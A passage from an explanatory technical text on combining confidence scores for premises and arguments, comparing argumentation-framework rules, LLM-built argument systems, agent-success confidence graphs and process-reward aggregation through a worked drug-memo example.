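| Wikibio-GPT3 | GPT-3.5 | 0.731 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Wikibio-GPT3 | Llama 3 8B | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.740 |

Hou and colleagues report improvements of 3% to 9% on the first two datasets, across AUROC and a second measure. On AUROC alone, their method leads the best alternative by 0 to 3.4 points. On Wikibio-GPT3, a set of biographies, SelfCheckGPT did better with both models, even though the 120 labelled examples came from that dataset.

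The separate tests of the three ways to build a tree are more relevant to auditing an argument. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, using only corrected versions of the statement gave 0.774. Splitting the statement gave 0.679 and generating premises for and against it gave 0.702, both worse than asking the model once. The improvement therefore came mostly from considering rival answers. Newer models may write better premises, but these results don't support assuming that more premises make a verdict more reliable.

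Two features of BTProp would also need to change before an auditor used it on the memo. It gives every statement it splits a prior of 0.5, however many parts the statement has, so an argument with ten required premises starts no lower than one with two. The method is slow, because each claim takes several queries and the number of claims grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Hou and colleagues stopped at a depth of two.

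*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, groups BTProp with other methods that pass uncertainty through a structure of related claims. King and colleagues include BTProp's learned model in a later comparison of ways to combine scores. *Plato's Cave*, which checks research papers, instead uses a threshold function to let the quality of one claim limit confidence in the claims that depend on it. This prevents the common error of letting weak evidence inflate confidence in those claims, but the resulting trust scores aren't probabilities.

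## Weighing support and attack in argumentation frameworks

The drug memo gives only reasons in favour of its conclusion. An official might object that the county's doctors prefer an older drug, and a colleague might reply that the clinics have already agreed to switch. An argumentation framework records which arguments support or attack which others, and a rule is then used to calculate how strong each argument is in light of the others. The framework often needs only one number per argument, far fewer than a Bayesian network needs, but the meaning of those numbers is less clear.

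### Objections and replies

Phan Minh Dung introduced abstract argumentation frameworks in 1995. They contain only arguments and the attacks between them, and ignore what the arguments are about. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) evaluates them using a cautious method called grounded semantics. This method first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until it can accept no more. The reply about the clinics has no attackers, so it is accepted in the first round. It attacks the objection about the doctors and so defends the memo's argument, which is accepted in the second round. Without the reply, the objection would be accepted and the memo's argument would fail.

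Some conflicts between arguments can't be settled in favor of either side. In a well-known example that Prakken discusses, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The argument that he was a pacifist and the argument that he wasn't attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. Other semantics let a reader accept either one, but not both.

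Abstract frameworks don't measure strength, so a weak objection defeats a strong argument unless someone answers it. Quantitative bipolar frameworks let arguments support as well as attack each other, and they give each argument a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before anyone counts support and attack. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength from its base score, supporters and attackers.

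### The DF-QuAD rule

Antonio Rago and colleagues published one such rule, DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), in 2016. For each argument, it computes:

*g* = product of (1 − attacker's strength) − product of (1 − supporter's strength)

If there are no attackers or no supporters, that product counts as 1. The final strength is then:

- base score + (1 − base score) × *g*, if *g* is positive
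- base score − base score × |*g*|, if *g* is negative

An argument's strength rises from its base score towards 1 when support outweighs attack, and falls towards 0 when attack outweighs support. The calculation starts with the arguments furthest from the conclusion, so a reply weakens an objection before the objection affects anything else.

The quadratic energy rule, which Nico Potyka published in 2018, adds the strengths instead. Its *g* is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. The final strength moves from the base score toward 1 if *g* is positive, or toward 0 if *g* is negative, by a fraction *g*² ÷ (1 + *g*²) of the distance.

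The table shows the results of applying both rules to the memo's conclusion, with a base score of 0.5. The merged argument has a strength of 0.54, which is the probability that all four required premises are true, assuming they are independent.

| What the auditor enters | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Four required premises as separate supporters | 0.9999 | 0.96 |
| One merged argument of strength 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
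| Merged argument and an objection of strength 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| The same, and a reply of strength 0.8 to the objection | 0.71 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the product for the supporters is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.00015, so *g* is almost 1 and the conclusion looks nearly certain. If the base score were 0, this would be the formula for convergent reasons. DF-QuAD therefore treats every supporter as able to support the conclusion on its own. If the auditor discovers that the county can't obtain the drug at all and sets P2 to 0, the conclusion's strength only falls from 0.9999 to 0.9993.

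The auditor has to join linked premises into one argument before applying either rule. Even then, if P2 is refuted and scores 0, the merged argument has no strength and the conclusion returns to its base score of 0.5, whereas the Bayesian model gave it 0.05. For the county's failure to get the drug to count against the conclusion, the auditor has to enter that failure as an attacker.

Under DF-QuAD, one supporter with a strength of 1 makes the supporters' product 0, so the other supporters make no difference. Under quadratic energy they can still make a difference, but squaring *g* makes small differences tiny. The reply about the clinics raises the conclusion from 0.47 to 0.71 under DF-QuAD, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 under quadratic energy.

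### Looking inside the arguments

The merged argument's strength of 0.54 had to come from outside the framework. Structured approaches instead calculate an argument's strength from its contents. For deductive arguments, Anthony Hunter defined strength in 2013 as the probability that all the premises are true. Prakken's measure, applied earlier to the smoke and the fire, extends this to other arguments by including doubt about the inferences. The memo's inference has a strength of 0.8, so the argument's strength is 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43. Prakken notes that an argument with a strength below 0.5 may still have a conclusion more likely true than false.

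He also warns against settling a conflict by comparing two arguments' strengths. In his example about Denmark, suppose 90% of all residents speak Danish, but 75% of the English-speaking academics there don't. For one of these academics, the argument that she speaks Danish is stronger (0.90 against 0.75), even though the more specific figure is the better guide. The two numbers can't both be probabilities about her, since they add up to more than 1. In the Nixon example, neither group is more specific. We need the share of Republican Quakers who are pacifists, and neither the figure for Quakers nor the figure for Republicans determines it.

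Prakken solves this by taking all the strengths from one consistent set of probabilities. Any argument with a strength above 0.5 then survives every attack. But he doubts that people will usually have the probabilities this requires, and anyone who had them could calculate the conclusion's probability without the framework.

A more practical approach lets a group of premises, called assumptions, jointly attack or support something within the framework. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*. In their example, a picnic is a bad idea if the forecast is bad and no friends are around. If these two assumptions have scores of 0.1 and 0.2, multiplying them gives the joint attack a strength of 0.02, while taking the minimum gives 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, a picnic with a base score of 1 then has a final strength of 0.98 or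 0.90, respectively.

Rapberger and colleagues list properties that a rule for combining such a group should have. For example, adding an assumption should never make the group stronger, adding one that is certain should change nothing, and the group should never be stronger than its weakest member. The product and the minimum (the weakest-link principle) have all the listed properties, while the sum and the maximum have only the most basic one, that a group of one keeps its own score. The list therefore doesn't settle the choice between the product and the minimum. That choice matters for the memo, because multiplying its required premises gives the conclusion 0.77, while taking their minimum gives 0.85.

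Frameworks can also contain loops, for instance when two arguments attack each other. A program then has to update the strengths repeatedly, and they may never settle. In tests on artificial frameworks, the strengths settled in 90% of cases with the method of Rapberger and colleagues, compared with about 70% after the frameworks were converted to ordinary quantitative ones. The memo's framework has no loops, so one pass is enough.

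### Language models that write both sides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, published in 2025, have a language model build the framework itself. Given a claim, their system, ArgLLM, works in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, so the framework has seven arguments including the claim.
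2. The model gives each argument a base score. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in it.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if this is above 0.5.

In one illustration, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, so *g* is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and the claim ends at 0.75. This requires a base score of about 0.7, which is the model's own confidence in the claim before any argument. A neutral base score would have given 0.575 with the same two arguments, so most of the final confidence came from the base score.

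The accuracies show the same pattern. Freedman and colleagues used 500 claims from each of three collections: TruthfulClaim, about common misconceptions; StrategyClaim, whose claims require several steps of reasoning; and MedClaim, from medical exams. Half the claims in each were true. In the table, "step by step" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the last two columns are for the version with one argument on each side.

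| Model and test | Asked directly | Step by step | Confidence in the claim | Arguments, neutral base score | Arguments and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
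| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

With a neutral base score, the arguments did worse than asking the model directly. Adding them to the model's confidence improved accuracy by four points for Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, but by two points or less in the other rows. The best of four ArgLLM versions beat the best of three direct methods in only six of the 22 combinations of model and test. With 500 claims, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

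In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim, a program merges the arguments into one framework, and GPT-4o mini scores them. With a neutral base score for the claim, the simplest version's accuracy was 71.5% on TruthfulClaim, 69.5% on StrategyClaim and 58.0% on MedClaim. Having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. The best version then reached 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. The other models' arguments improved accuracy on the misconceptions in TruthfulClaim, made little difference on StrategyClaim and lowered accuracy on MedClaim, possibly because the small models know less medicine.

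Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate in which two models argue and GPT-4o mini picks the winner. The debate's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first and which side it took, ranging from 59.4% to 84.2% with Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim. MArgE, which has no speaking order, reached 81.8% with the same two models.

When several models write the same argument, the framework may count it more than once. One supporting argument of strength 0.7 raises a claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.85, but three copies raise it to 0.99. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, which lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. But accuracy is a poor test of double counting, because copies usually push a claim's strength further in the direction it was already going, which increases the apparent confidence without changing the verdict.

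### Trained scorers

The systems above use models without further training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to assign base scores. The claim's own base score is always 0.5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and training adjusts the model to bring that strength closer to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. The system labels a claim false if its strength is at most one third, true if it is at least two thirds, and uncertain in between.

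The experiments used the open model Qwen3-8B on two collections, where guessing would score about 33%. On the first, which mixes factual claims with debate questions, arguments with untrained scores reached 58.5%, the best trained scorer reached 67.7%, and the best direct method, also trained, reached 65.9%. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, untrained scores reached 40.6%, a different trained scorer reached 47.1%, and the best direct method reached 48.5%. Training the scorer clearly improved the argument-based system, but only to about the level of the direct methods. Training the model to write better arguments added little, and combining both kinds of training did no better than training the scorer alone.

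### Designs for particular tasks

Han and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions, such as which side won an online debate or whether a petitioner won in the Supreme Court. Their own method, Qnt-Arg, has the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript. It also gives each argument two ratings, one for how good it is and one for how strongly it bears on its target. The second rating becomes the weight on the link to the target, and DF-QuAD multiplies the argument's strength by that weight.

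| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral base score | 64.64% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral base score, one rating per argument | 72.37% |
| The same, with separate ratings for arguments and links | 74.75% |
| The same, with Perplexity Decider's probability as the base score | 78.41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked directly | 74.38% |
| Perplexity Decider asked directly | 76.99% |

(These are the versions with two levels of arguments. Perplexity Decider is a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text.)

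Arguments based on what the speakers said were much more useful than ones the model invented for and against the outcome. But with a neutral base score, using the speakers' arguments only did as well as asking DeepSeek directly. The complete method beat Perplexity Decider by 1.4 points, and most of the gain came from questions where Decider was unsure. Where Decider was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. The questions are also about who won, which isn't the same as who was right.

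The formula itself contributed some of the accuracy. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same arguments, ratings and starting probability and asked it to decide, its accuracy was 75.07%, more than three percentage points below DF-QuAD's.

The second method, Qlt-Arg, returns to Dung's frameworks to check facts against retrieved documents. A piece of evidence attacks any less credible piece that contradicts it. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article below it attributed the hole to violent vomiting. The credibility model scored the article's text at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. Given this information, DeepSeek correctly changed its answer from yes to no.

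With ten pieces of evidence per question, grounded semantics accepted every piece in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so there was usually nothing to resolve. Han and colleagues therefore tried using the method only when it rejected at least one piece. This beat giving DeepSeek the evidence without a framework in all six of their settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. ArgRAG, an earlier method that puts retrieved evidence into a quantitative framework, did worse than giving DeepSeek the evidence alone in all six, by 3 to 16 points.

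### Can a strength serve as a probability?

In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) describe a system that helps companies label industrial data. They call its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities", though an official who sees a final strength of 0.77 will probably read it as a 77% chance. Under their rule, an argument with no supporters or attackers gets a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score.

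DF-QuAD leaves such an argument at its base score, but the strengths it computes aren't automatically probabilities either. It gives the memo's merged argument a strength of 0.77, while quadratic energy gives 0.61 from the same inputs, and the framework provides no way to tell which is closer to the truth. The accuracies above don't help, because they measure only the verdicts.

With a single supporter and no attackers, we can work out what DF-QuAD's number would mean. The 0.77 is exactly what the total-probability formula gives for an inference strength of 1 and a failure case of 0.5. In other words, the rule assumes that the conclusion is certain if all four premises are true and has an even chance if any premise is false. The earlier estimates for the memo were 0.8 and 0.2. An auditor can reproduce them with a base score of 0.2 and a link weight of 0.75:

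0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.52

This matches the Bayesian result only because the auditor chose the inputs to fit it. The base score had to be the probability of the conclusion when a premise is false, not a neutral 0.5 or the official's confidence before reading the memo. When there are also attackers, DF-QuAD subtracts one product from another, and the result no longer has such a simple interpretation.

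Base scores from language models add to the problem. The ArgLLM instructions ask the model for a single score that covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that the argument is doubtful but would be strong evidence if true, or that it is certainly true but weak evidence. Qnt-Arg at least rates the two separately.

Training could bring strengths closer to probabilities. Freedman and colleagues' 2026 system is trained on the squared difference between a claim's strength and its label, which rewards calibrated strengths for claims that are either true or false. But the system is also trained to give uncertain claims a strength of 0.5, which is a label for unsettled questions rather than an observed frequency. Someone would still have to compare the strengths with outcomes to check whether they are calibrated.

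### What a user can contest

Developers of these systems say their main benefit is contestability, meaning that a user can see each part of the reasoning, dispute it and change the result. To make this precise, Freedman and colleagues' 2024 ArgLLM paper calls an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The reply about the clinics is pro because it attacks an attacker. The paper proves that under DF-QuAD, raising a pro argument's base score or adding a new pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it, whereas a user who types an objection into a chatbot has no such guarantee.

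In one example, ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false because an attacking argument had a base score of 0.9. A user who noticed that the argument's reasoning was fallacious could change the label to true by lowering the score to 0.5.

However, the guarantee covers only the direction of a change, not its size. Suppose the auditor enters the memo's four premises as separate supporters, and an official then proves that the county can't get the drug. The conclusion's strength falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993, which is too little to matter, even though the official has won the argument. Contesting a premise is therefore useful only if the framework has the right structure.

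The explanation is also incomplete. It is faithful, as its developers say, in the sense that a user can recompute the verdict from the displayed scores, but it doesn't show why the model gave an argument 0.9 instead of 0.6. This matters most for the claim's own base score, which contributed much to the results in the ArgLLM and MArgE tests but is given without reasons.

Training can make the displayed scores less meaningful too. Freedman and colleagues checked whether their scorers ranked arguments in the expected order of quality, with 1 as a perfect match. Untrained scores reached 0.88, but the scorer with the highest accuracy on the first collection reached only 0.71. It had learned to give scores that produce the right verdict, so they could mislead a user who reads them as ratings of the arguments. Additional training on ranking raised the match to 0.92, but that scorer's accuracy on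 the first collection was 58.4% instead of 67.7%.

Finally, contesting a result depends on human reviewers. Akhtar and Freeman worry that reviewers will approve whatever they see with one click, so their design records every argument that a reviewer accepts, rejects, changes or adds. Their rule gives an added argument a base score of 0.85, and they note that removing an argument can affect the result more than a modest change to its score. The papers on ArgLLM, MArgE and trained scorers all leave tests with human users to future work, so it is unknown how often people would spot a wrong score in a framework, or whether seeing the arguments would make them trust a wrong verdict more.

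## Checking an aggregation method and reporting its result

For the drug memo's four required premises, the average is 0.86, the minimum 0.70, the product 0.54 and the Fréchet lower bound 0.45. An auditor can narrow the choice among these rules by making small changes to the list of premises and checking whether each rule's result responds sensibly.

### Three tests for a rule

Adding a true but irrelevant premise should never raise confidence in the conclusion, since a correct approval date is no reason to expect fewer hospital admissions. Adding a requirement shouldn't raise it either, because five requirements are never more likely to all hold than the first four. Stating a premise twice shouldn't lower it, because the repetition adds no doubt.

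The table applies these tests to the memo. It includes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores.

| Rule | Four required premises | Six peripheral claims added | Requirement at 0.95 added | P4 stated twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
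| Lower bound | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The minimum passes all three tests, and both kinds of mean fail all three. The product and the lower bound fail only the third, though they also drop slightly when the list includes peripheral claims, so the auditor should remove those claims first.

But the minimum still doesn't depend on the number of premises, so adding an independent premise lowers it only if the new premise has the lowest score. No formula that uses only the scores can handle both independent and repeated premises. Suppose a list contains two premises at 0.70. If the second repeats the first, the probability that both are true is 0.70, but if they are independent it is 0.49. The scores are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to add information about how the premises are related. The chain rule includes this information by using the probability of each premise given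 that the earlier ones are true, which is 1 for a repeated premise.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

These tests can rule out a formula, but they can't show that its results match what happens. King and colleagues had outcomes to compare with, because they estimated whether AI agents had completed their tasks and a program then checked whether they had. Their method, Confidence Reasoning Graphs, has four steps:

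1. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into narrower conditions, or restates a general condition in terms of the particular task. It can repeat this for up to five levels.
2. The model links each final condition to events in the agent's log, and marks each event as supporting the condition, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
3. In a separate query for each final condition, a model reads the linked evidence and a shortened log, and gives the probability that the condition holds.
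4. A program multiplies these probabilities.

The main tests covered 2,094 runs by three agent models on software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), office work (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with written guidance (SkillsBench). With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B as the scorer, the graphs had calibration errors of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11, compared with 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 when the same model stated its confidence directly. The graphs were not clearly better at telling successes from failures. Their AUROCs were 0.57, 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65 for stated confidence.

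Most of the improvement came from scoring the conditions separately and multiplying the scores. On a smaller set of runs, a model that reasoned in a similar way without building a graph had a calibration error of 0.38. Giving a model the finished graph and asking for one overall number reduced the error only to 0.35, while multiplying the separate scores reduced it to 0.10.

Anyone with records of past outcomes can also use them to fit a one-number correction to the confidence scores, which is a simpler option. When King and colleagues did this with labelled runs, the error of stated confidence on the office tasks fell from 0.49 to 0.16. The graph method's error fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on those tasks but rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on SWE-Bench Verified, so a correction fitted to one set of tasks may not suit another.

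### The rules on identical graphs

King and colleagues compared aggregation rules on the same graphs and scores, changing only the formula. They used 192 runs from EnterpriseOps-Gym and 187 from SWE-Smith, a set of artificial software bugs.

| Rule | Calibration error, EnterpriseOps-Gym | AUROC, EnterpriseOps-Gym | Calibration error, SWE-Smith | AUROC, SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
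| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Belief Tree Propagation's learned model | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The product led on the office tasks, but the learned model from Belief Tree Propagation did better on SWE-Smith. That model needs labelled examples and did much worse on the office tasks.

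King and colleagues also measured how useful the estimates are to someone deciding which runs to accept. On their scale, accepting nothing scores 0, and confident mistakes lower the score most. On the office tasks, the average scored −0.43, the minimum −0.07 and the product 0.08, so a user who relied on the average would have done better to reject every run.

The average and the minimum ranked the office runs slightly better than the product, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.72 against 0.67. With 192 runs, that gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because every extra condition lowers the product, even when a longer list of conditions doesn't mean a harder task. The minimum might therefore work as well as the product for deciding which of fifty memos to reread first, but an auditor who needs a probability has more reason to use the product.

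The comparison is limited because King and colleagues had used these development tasks while writing their prompts, and because they give no margins of error for the differences between rules.

### Flawed graphs and errors that may cancel

Many of the graphs broke the assumptions behind the multiplication. In the sample of 300 that King and colleagues checked for overlap, the same three language models also judged whether each condition was necessary for the claim above it. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, between 42% and 64% of the conditions in Qwen's graphs were judged necessary, depending on which model was judging. For graphs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 65% to 80%. Any doubt about an unnecessary condition lowers the product for no good reason, just as doubt about a peripheral claim left on the list does.

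Missing evidence can cause larger errors. In one office task, an agent entered a status that the system didn't allow, then corrected it and finished the job. The graph included the rejected entry but not the correction, so the condition about following policy scored 0.10 and the product fell to 0.08, although the run had succeeded. A user could still trace the low number to that condition, find the correction in the log and overrule the estimate.

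It is surprising that multiplying such scores was well calibrated, but overconfidence and the neglect of dependence may have partly cancelled. For example, suppose two conditions are always both true or both false, and each has a real probability of 0.64. If an overconfident model gives each a score of 0.80, the product is 0.64, which is the correct probability that both are true. Correcting only the overconfidence would make the result worse, because multiplying two scores of 0.64 gives about 0.41.

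The average estimates are compatible with this hypothesis but don't establish it. With Qwen, the average confidence on the three main benchmarks was 0.70, 0.39 and 0.48, close to the agents' success rates of 0.73, 0.39 and 0.49. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same formula gave 0.59, 0.15 and 0.40, which is far too low for the office tasks. So if errors do cancel, they don't cancel for every model. A direct test would be to have people label the individual conditions and check whether the scores are calibrated before they are multiplied.

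All of this evidence comes from agent tasks, not prose arguments. A program can check within minutes whether an agent succeeded, and a model can list conditions that nearly guarantee success, but neither is possible for the memo's conclusion. The results are a good reason to prefer the product to the average for required premises, but they don't show that the product will be calibrated for memos.

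### Scores for steps in mathematics

Mathematical solutions are also useful for comparing rules, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a program combines the scores to choose the best of several solutions to the same problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of combining the step scores. The table gives the average accuracy of each over seven sets of problems when the program chose among eight solutions. Choosing the most common answer instead was right 66.2% of the time.

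| Reward model | Source of its step labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Model judge and completions | 68.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Model judge and completions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Completions | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Completions | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |

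Zhang and colleagues argue that the best rule depends on what a step's score means. If people or a model judge have labelled each step as right or wrong, the score estimates whether that step is correct, and multiplying the scores makes sense. Labels can also come from completions, where a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and a program records how often it reaches the right answer. A score based on these labels is already a forecast for the whole solution, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt again at every step, and the last score alone should work best.

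Their results only partly support this. Using the last step worked best for the Math-Shepherd model but worst for the RLHFlow model, which also learned from completions. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the last step no longer beat the product for the Math-Shepherd model (69.3% compared with 69.5%).

The argument is sound, and it is also the reason to read P3 as a claim about what patients will do if the county supplies the drug.

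Other comparisons don't agree on a winner:

- *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found that the last step works poorly for reward models trained on human labels and much better for some others.
- *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found a slight advantage for the average but adopted the minimum, on the principle that a single error invalidates a proof.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, found the geometric mean best or close to it.
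- *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found overall differences of one point or less between the last step and the product.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in using the product for some reward models and the minimum for others.

An average can do well here because the program only has to rank solutions to the same problem. These studies therefore provide little evidence about which rule gives the right confidence in one argument.

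When step scores are multiplied, leaving out a step can raise the product. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) gives the example of a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the third step raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, even if the solution needs that step. Zheng then placed solutions with a deleted step among 32 candidates, rescored them with the reward model, and recorded how often this changed which solution was selected. Across seven reward models and two sets of problems, the selection changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product than with the geometric mean. For the one Qwen model tested, the gap was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

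The writer of a memo can benefit from the same effect by leaving out a premise. If the drug memo never mentioned whether the trial's patients resemble the county's, the product of the other three premises would be 0.77, the same as if someone had confirmed P4. The geometric mean would rise as well, from 0.86 to 0.92. To prevent this, the auditor should use the sufficiency test to look for missing premises and settle the list before calculating anything.

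### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Safety engineers have debated such calculations. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results when practitioners used it. Proponents usually presented one worked example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or studies of past cases. They examined 12 proposals, according to Rushby (2017), and found counterexamples in which methods produce implausible results.

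Newer work is open to the same criticism. Herd and colleagues demonstrate their 2026 method on a single example with illustrative inputs. The drug memo's 0.52 also comes from an invented case, and its plausibility is not evidence that the method works.

Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and reviewing safety arguments, uses probability only as a supplement. Its main aim is an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that reviewers have searched for objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Slides from NCC Group (2024), a company involved in the framework, mention a "conservative sum of doubts". For the memo's premises, that sum would be 0.55, which gives the lower bound of 0.45. The slides describe the purpose as exploring assessments and trade-offs, not delivering a verdict.

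Supporters of Assurance 2.0 have also proposed a way to calculate confidence that depends on how the parts of an argument are related, using tools such as the Fréchet bounds. They show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect it. This answers only part of the critique, because a method can avoid every known counterexample and still produce numbers that don't match actual outcomes.

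The comparison by King and colleagues is closer to the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for, since it checks estimates against outcomes. A health department could do the same with its own memos. If it collected 100 independent conclusions, each with an estimate of 0.52, and the estimates were right, usually between 42 and 62 would come true. That range is too wide to tell 0.52 from 0.45, but the department would need far fewer cases to reject the average score of 0.94. If ten independent conclusions each had a probability of 0.94, the chance of five or fewer coming true would be less than 1 in 5,000.

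### Reporting the drug memo

The official needs a range, a best estimate with its assumptions, the weakest premise and the most useful next check. A short report might read:

> The memo's case depends on four premises. If their four scores are right, the probability that all the premises are true is about 0.54 if they are independent, and between 0.45 and 0.70 however they depend on one another. Drug X has about an even chance of cutting admissions within a year, assuming that the chance is 0.8 if all the premises are true and 0.2 if any is false. Other reasonable assumptions give results from 0.37 to 0.72. The weakest premise is that the trial's patients resemble the county's. The most useful next check is to compare the two groups' ages and health.

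Without the proviso about the scores, a reader could easily mistake 0.45 for a guaranteed minimum. If every score is 0.03 too high, the range becomes 0.33 to 0.67.

The auditor can choose the next check by working out what would happen if each premise turned out to be true or false. This table treats the premises as independent and uses the earlier probabilities for the conclusion: 0.80 if all four premises are true, 0.35 if only P4 is false and 0.05 if P1, P2 or P3 is false.

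| Premise checked | Score now | Probability that all four are true, if confirmed | Probability of the conclusion, if confirmed | Probability of the conclusion, if refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: The trial found the effect | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| P2: The county can supply the drug | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| P3: Patients will take it as prescribed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| P4: The trial's patients resemble the county's | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

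Confirming P4 would raise both probabilities the most. Refuting P1 would lower them more than refuting P4 would, but it is much less likely. If we weight each outcome by its probability, checking P4 would change the conclusion's probability by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.09 for P2 or P3 and 0.05 for P1.

The best check also depends on the decision. Suppose the official will buy the drug only if its probability of working is at least 0.6. At 0.52 she would not buy it, and P4 is the only premise whose confirmation alone would change her decision. If she needs only 0.5, she would buy it now, and the auditor should look for findings that could lower the probability below 0.5. A phone call to the wholesaler about P2 might then be a better first step than a long study of the patients, because it is quick and could bring the probability down to 0.05. Few real checks settle a premise completely,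 so these figures show the most that a check could change the probability.

### When to give no number

The auditor shouldn't report a probability if the checker's scores measure how closely a passage matches a claim, or if nobody has tested the scores' calibration on similar claims. Multiplying such scores produces a number with no clear meaning. The auditor can still list the required premises, say which have the weakest evidence, and explain what would settle them.

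A very wide range is another reason not to report a single number. In the earlier example of twenty required premises at 0.95, the bounds are 0 and 0.95, so reporting 0.36 would present the assumption of independence as a finding. In such cases the auditor should look for shared sources and causes first, or say that the premises don't settle the question.

If an auditor has good scores for the premises but no basis for estimating the inference strength, they should report the joint probability of the premises, label it as that, and give no number for the conclusion. The same applies when the conclusion is too vague to check later. "Drug X is a promising option" might be defensible after almost any outcome, so the auditor should ask the writer for a more precise claim, such as "drug X will cut admissions within a year", before giving it a probability.

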